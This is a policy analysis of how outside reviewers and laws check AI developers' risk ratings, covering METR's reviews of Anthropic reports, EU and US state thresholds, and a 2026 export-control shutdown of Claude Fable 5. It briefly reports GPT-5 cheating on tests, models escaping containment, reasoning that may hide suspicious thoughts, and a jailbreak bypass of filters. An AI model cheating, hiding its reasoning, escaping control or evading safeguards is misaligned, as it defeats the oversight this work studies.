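In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR read an internal critique by another Anthropic team and the full report, including the parts Anthropic kept from the public. It also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability.

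Anthropic first said that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The redactions were small, and METR thought they were justified, since the missing details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. METR had more trouble checking Anthropic's claims. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into its newer models. It also wanted to look for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched the company's.

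### A rating that rested on 16 employees

The next rating was weaker. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk in those fields was low too.

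Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey in May. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 1%, so the risk could have been substantial even if all 16 had chosen it. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

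Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

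METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question and given too low an answer, nobody would have found out.

The wording may have encouraged low answers as well. Anthropic began the survey by telling employees that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the level above the protections that the company then used. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its experiments with software developers had suggested that they can't. In a post about its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement"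 to other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later Anthropic survey, asking how the company had worded the question and how long people spent answering.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously and create the same dangers.

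METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public release, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer on inadequate evidence. Some of METR's evidence came from the model's public use, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether release was safe.

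METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final drafts on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the rating nor the review covered.

### Progress at twice the old speed

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk from automated research as low, and its public version stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative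 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold.

METR published a larger study of Anthropic's research the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

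Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. The estimate is uncertain and changes with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
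| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the score | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current increase. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged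 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The study also shows how much outsiders can miss without internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's figures was "very unexpected".

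At least one outsider came closer using public information. Anthropic had said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded from this in July that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was comparable to the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed. Even a correct estimate would not have shown that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which concerns the pace of progress, not researchers' output.

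### Anthropic declares its threshold met

In early November, the same week that METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The disclosure was in an amended prospectus, a document that a company files before selling shares to the public. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it filed another amendment declaring that the company had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true because the assessment covered only one model.

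It is harder to say whether Anthropic was wrong in August. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company had crossed the threshold before it said it had. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's July wording as requiring both that progress is running, or is expected to run, at twice its best earlier pace and that AI is a plausible cause.

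METR's numbers don't show whether Anthropic met the first condition, because METR used a different comparison. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for part of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If so, the company could be moving at twice its pace in that period but less than twice its best earlier pace.

Whether the second condition is met depends on how strictly one reads it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI is then multiplying the pace by about 1.7, the same figure Lifland and colleagues derive. That is enough if AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, as Cotra reads the rule, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself.

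The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so no one can show that Anthropic rated its models too low in August. The stronger criticism is that the company publicly said it was below the threshold but privately told METR it might be above it. If Anthropic had been as cautious about automated research as it was about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, it would have declared the threshold met in August based on its private estimate.

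Anthropic could also have cited expected progress as a reason in August, since the July wording already allowed it. Its central estimate was just below two and models were still improving, so crossing the threshold must have looked likely. The company may have waited because it believed its estimate was probably too high.

METR published its verdict on the mid-July models 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, they advanced as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in more than seven months. A review this slow can correct the record, but it has little effect on how the company uses a model in the meantime.

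The timing doesn't show that METR's findings caused the declaration. Anthropic had seen METR's text before publication, because it chose the redactions, but it was also preparing to sell shares. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so Anthropic had another reason to be careful about what it said.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders have examined other companies' models, but reviews of the companies' own ratings are harder to find. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its 2025 release to judge whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a list of questions that made METR more confident in its test results. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and found many cases of cheating but little sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR was not checking how OpenAI had rated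 GPT-5 under its safety framework.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start operating without permission. METR said the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Here too, METR reached its own view of the risk. METR also lists tests of how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents, but these tests examine safeguards, which matter after a company has decided how dangerous its models are.

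In October 2026 Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

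DeepMind may simply be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is. But in an interview published in late November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. No outside evaluator seems to have studied DeepMind's internal data as METR studied Anthropic's. METR could rule out growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration because it had seen the company's figures. Outsiders have to take DeepMind's word that computing power helps explain its best score.

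### Who decides what the reviewers see

Anthropic gave METR very different access from one review to the next. For a pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

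| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Could check it for confidential information | Nothing |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Private supplement, earlier documents, written answers | Could redact or veto it | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company data, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version | Not stated |
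| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could redact or veto it | Nothing |
| Pace of research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks with internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October 2026 review, which had the narrowest access, but removed a lot from the November study, which had the widest. Reviewers who see more of a company's secrets can reach better conclusions, but they can share less of the basis for those conclusions with the public. METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its report, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

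METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though the company gave it free use of its models for the November study. METR still depends on companies to invite it back, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, so METR has a reason to be gentle. Its criticism of the February and August reports suggests that it isn't very gentle, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been harsher without that pressure.

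The reviews also can't show whether Anthropic is more often too lenient or too cautious. Anthropic had claimed that risk was low in the February and August reports that METR criticized, so the main error METR could find was a rating that was too low. METR did not review any decision to place a model over a threshold, such as the one about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. An outsider who re-examined those decisions might find some of them too strict.

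More reviews would still provide little evidence about the industry as a whole if companies kept choosing whether to take part. Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish unwelcome findings, which a company with worse ratings might not have done. A developer that expects a bad review can decline to invite reviewers unless the law requires audits.

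## AI laws with fixed thresholds in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Unlike voluntary reviews, these laws are mandatory. The European and Californian laws identify the models mainly by the number of computing operations used to train them, a criterion that legislators set and developers apply by counting their own operations.

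### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. Open-source developers of these models also lose an exemption from some documentation duties, according to the Commission's guidelines as reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

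Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. First, it can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Tests and benchmarks can also show that a model below that threshold has them. Second, the Commission can decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria from an annex to the Act. The model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to a list of answers from the Commission.

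A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue in the same notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. This rebuttable presumption works like precautionary designation, because an unclear case counts as dangerous.

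The timing could make rebuttal difficult. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer has to base its case on the model's capabilities. But a company that plans a training run of 3×10²⁵ operations knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission and argue from forecasts before it has a finished model to test.

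The best case for a rebuttal may be a model that used a lot of computation but is well behind the leaders, because the Commission's description of systemic risk focuses on the most advanced models. More models will lag this far behind as the leaders improve. But an older model can help with a weapon as much as it did when it was new, so if the Commission accepted this argument too readily, it would designate too few models.

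The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including one whose developer failed to report it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation with a "qualified alert", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes as an addition to officials' own monitoring. A developer whose model is designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. The article doesn't extend this right to developers whose initial arguments the Commission rejected.

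### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

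The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so officials must have had some idea who those developers were, presumably from notifications. But by early December the Commission did not appear to have published the list of such models that the Act requires, and no rebuttal or designation on the Commission's own initiative seems to have become public. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, but that is a weak reason for publishing no list at all. Without a published list, outsiders can't tell whether companies have reported every model they should, or how readily the Commission accepts their arguments.

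The scientific panel is also new. Its members took up their posts in June 2026 and have helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. The European Commission's account of the panel's November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no qualified alerts.

Those incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, but a company can use a model for months without selling it. In December, Anthropic disclosed results for three unreleased models, and the newest was significantly more capable than its best released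 model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

The Commission also relies on developers to count computation honestly. In November, The Future Society and two other groups argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify their claims about computation and test results (summarized in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Public estimates would be a poor substitute for verification, since Anthropic says people have often overestimated the computation behind its models.

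### Systems whose makers can exempt themselves

The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers uses of AI in sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A company whose system falls in one of the sensitive areas can conclude that it isn't high-risk because it only does a narrow or procedural task. Software that sorts job applications by date might qualify for this exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The company makes this judgement itself, whereas the developer of a model above 10²⁵ operations has to persuade the Commission.

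The difference may be partly because officials can read a few dozen arguments about frontier models but could hardly do the same for every piece of office software. Registration helps officials look for companies that have wrongly exempted themselves, much as the annual encryption report does in American export control. In 2025 the Commission proposed reducing the registration burden for these companies, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The change could leave officials with less to check.

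The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that became law in July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 in the sensitive areas and August 2028 for AI in products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that wrongly calls its system exempt therefore avoids few duties for now. The consolidated text of the Act shows no changes to the procedure for models with systemic risk.

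### Three American states

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

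New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
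| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Compulsory independent audits | No | Not compared here | Every year from 2028 |

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, equal to 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law's main duties apply to. The European maximum is many times higher.

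The laws cover certain companies without deciding which of their models are dangerous. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The company sets those thresholds, tests its models against them and chooses the safeguards. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

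California does define the danger its thresholds are meant to address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an AI committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, as it arguably could under Meta's framework.

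A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for automated research would be allowed as long as the company explained it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would protect many honest mistakes, and perhaps some mistakes that benefit the company.

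Europe divides the work similarly. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on developers' own criteria. Developers decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare while leaving the choices to them.

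Illinois's audits will put more pressure on companies over how they apply their thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much the audits find will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its own policy might have caught the survey answer that the company wrongly counted as a no, but might have had no grounds to object when it rewrote a threshold. If a company's models improve as fast as Anthropic's recently have, an annual audit could mostly describe models the company has already replaced.

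### Which models and developers escape

Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, so California's threshold can be tested on real products. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) or other material changes. Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, so counting it doesn't bring these models under the law.

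The running total might matter, though. Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10²⁵ operations, then releases three successive updates that each take another 2×10²⁵. The totals are 7, 9 and 11×10²⁵, so the third update is a frontier model even though no single stage used more than half the threshold. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the computation for a single training effort. If Anthropic counted each update separately, some of its models could be over California's threshold.

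Vladimir Nesov guessed, in a reply to backslashN, that the models below 10²⁶ probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, while Mythos and Fable used more. If he is right, California's law would not have required any assessment of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated using a survey of 16 employees. METR would then have had no rating to criticize if Anthropic had done only what the law required.

A model can also stay below the threshold because a larger model helped to train it. A company might use 2×10²⁶ operations to train a large model, have it write practice problems and solutions, and then train a smaller model on them with 3×10²⁵ operations. The smaller model could gain much of the larger one's ability. California's wording doesn't mention computation used to generate training data, so only the large model is clearly above the threshold.

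People who modify somebody else's model may not be covered either. To be a frontier developer, a person has to use, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. A group that downloaded a frontier model and used a little computation to make it better at hacking would probably not qualify, because the original developer did most of the training.

| Case | European Union | California |
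|---|---|---|
| A company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 5×10²⁵ operations | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| A laboratory with no revenue trains a model with 2×10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk | A frontier model, but its developer needs no safety framework |
| A model trained with 8×10²⁴ is unusually good at hacking | In the class if tests show high impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |
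| A large company trains a model with 2×10²⁶ and uses it only internally | Unclear | A frontier model, and the company must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use |

Most of the Claude models that fall below California's threshold are probably above the European one. Some may not be, since Anthropic says it used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations in many cases. If New York and Illinois use California's threshold and count operations the same way, the same models fall below the threshold there too.

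California's legislators knew that their definition could become outdated. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may call for more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review, but the legislature would have to pass them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of the legislature, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that the threshold is under review.

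A fixed threshold can become outdated quickly. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that needed 10²⁶ operations to reach a dangerous ability would need about 3.3×10²⁵ a year later and 1.1×10²⁵ after two years. Shortly after that, the number of operations needed would fall below the European threshold. Companies with much smaller budgets could then afford to develop the same ability, and many of them would be below the states' revenue threshold.

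### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, want to use them only as a first filter. It would then matter little if a few harmless models exceeded the threshold, because capability tests would clear them. California's law roughly follows this plan, since large developers use their own capability thresholds to determine which safeguards their frontier models need.

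But only models above the threshold get a second look, so a first filter can correct for including a harmless model but not for missing a dangerous one. The threshold should therefore be low enough to catch almost everything dangerous, and Anthropic's figures suggest that 10²⁶ operations no longer is. Europe's version is better designed because the Commission can add models as well as excuse them, while California gives no agency the power to add any. The Commission also treats language models above 10²³ operations as general-purpose models, whose developers have to keep technical documentation. Officials can request this documentation to look for dangerous models between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

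The European approach needs staff. The AI Office had more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 worked in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 is right, each of those 40 people will have about three to eight models above the threshold to cover, in addition to their other work. Most of the models will need little attention if they are far behind the frontier, but officials would still have to read the rebuttals. Looking for dangerous models below the threshold would take additional time.

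Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, might make a better filter than a count of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. A company that finds a more efficient method gets a lower loss from the same computation, so a limit based on loss would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking in that later phase without its loss changing. California's count of operations at least includes the later phase. Pachocki meant for companies to adopt the limits themselves, and a government that used them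 would have to verify a number that AI companies have rarely shared.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Legislators could instead regulate every model made by a company that is large enough or spends enough on AI. A company couldn't escape such a law by training more efficiently, and it would have to consider its small and unreleased models as well as its flagship. Officials could check revenue or spending in audited accounts, which is easier than reconstructing how much computation went into a model.

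California's revenue test already does part of this, but the law's duties apply to frontier models. Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law requires its safety framework to cover only the models above that threshold. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other models. Extending the framework and reporting duties to all of a large developer's models would close much of the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed, without bringing any new companies under the law.

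A revenue threshold wouldn't help with companies that sell little, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Spending on AI research would be a better test for such a laboratory, but it would still miss a small group that modifies a downloaded model. A limit low enough to catch that group would also cover many companies that do nothing dangerous. Europe's power to designate individual models seems more useful in these cases, provided that officials find out about the models.

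Large companies also make many harmless models, such as spam filters, and a full safety report on each would waste effort. A law that applied to whole companies would need someone to sort the harmless models from the rest. If it relied on thresholds set by the company, as California does, it would cover more models but let the company decide which ones are dangerous.

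## The United States government's designation of AI models in 2026

Congress has not explicitly given federal agencies a power like the European Commission's to designate AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration instead used an executive order, the export rules and requests to companies to control the most capable models.

### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Claude Mythos Preview drew attention to how AI could help hackers. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

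According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The phrase literally refers to setting the threshold, but it could also cover deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Either way, the government sets the threshold and applies it. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

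The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government's access would come before the partners' access, so the public could wait more than 30 days. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designation is therefore partly a way to get a model to defenders before attackers can use it.

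The order disclaims any licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, but another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that models of this class "present significant risks" because they are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a limited group of organizations that defend important systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

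Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch anyone using one.

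Anthropic treated the model as dangerous without its filters but safe enough to sell with them. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of this plan several times and that they had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

### How the government shut the models down

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

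Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received an "is informed" letter, a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

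The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

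The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic kept coordinating with officials over who else could use Mythos.

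### What each side said

David Sacks, who still advised the White House on AI, gave the administration's account on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that, in Sacks's account, Amodei refused and the government acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

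Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. Anthropic said it had seen the bypass used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over bypasses this small would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

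Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

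Officials have said less about the technical evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, wouldn't tell Congress whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks and said that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

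That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have done some of that testing after the order. But less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so unless CAISI already had relevant results, it had little time to evaluate what Amazon had found.

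### The security experts' protest

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it, including at least 26 from current or former corporate heads of security. The signatories argued that the bypass only helped people secure code, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They also thought that keeping good tools from defenders would do more to help attackers, who could use Chinese models only months behind the American ones.

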